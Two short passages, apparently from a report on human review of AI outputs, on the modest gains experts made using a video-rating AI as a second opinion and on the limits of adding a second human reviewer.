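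The experts used the video-rating AI as a second opinion. Where its scores were unaltered, the experts' average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. But the researcher who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments. With references based only on the experts' original scores, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No comparison group scored the videos twice without the AI, so some of the improvement may come from scoring the videos a second time.

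The EDPS also suggests a second human reviewer, who can check the first one's decision or judge the case independently. If two reviewers each caught 44% of errors and rejected 10% of sound outputs, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 69% of errors but wrongly flag 19% of sound outputs. In practice they would catch fewer errors, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. All twelve teaching experts accepted the mistake about meiosis, and a thirteenth might well have done the same. A biologist would probably have noticed it.
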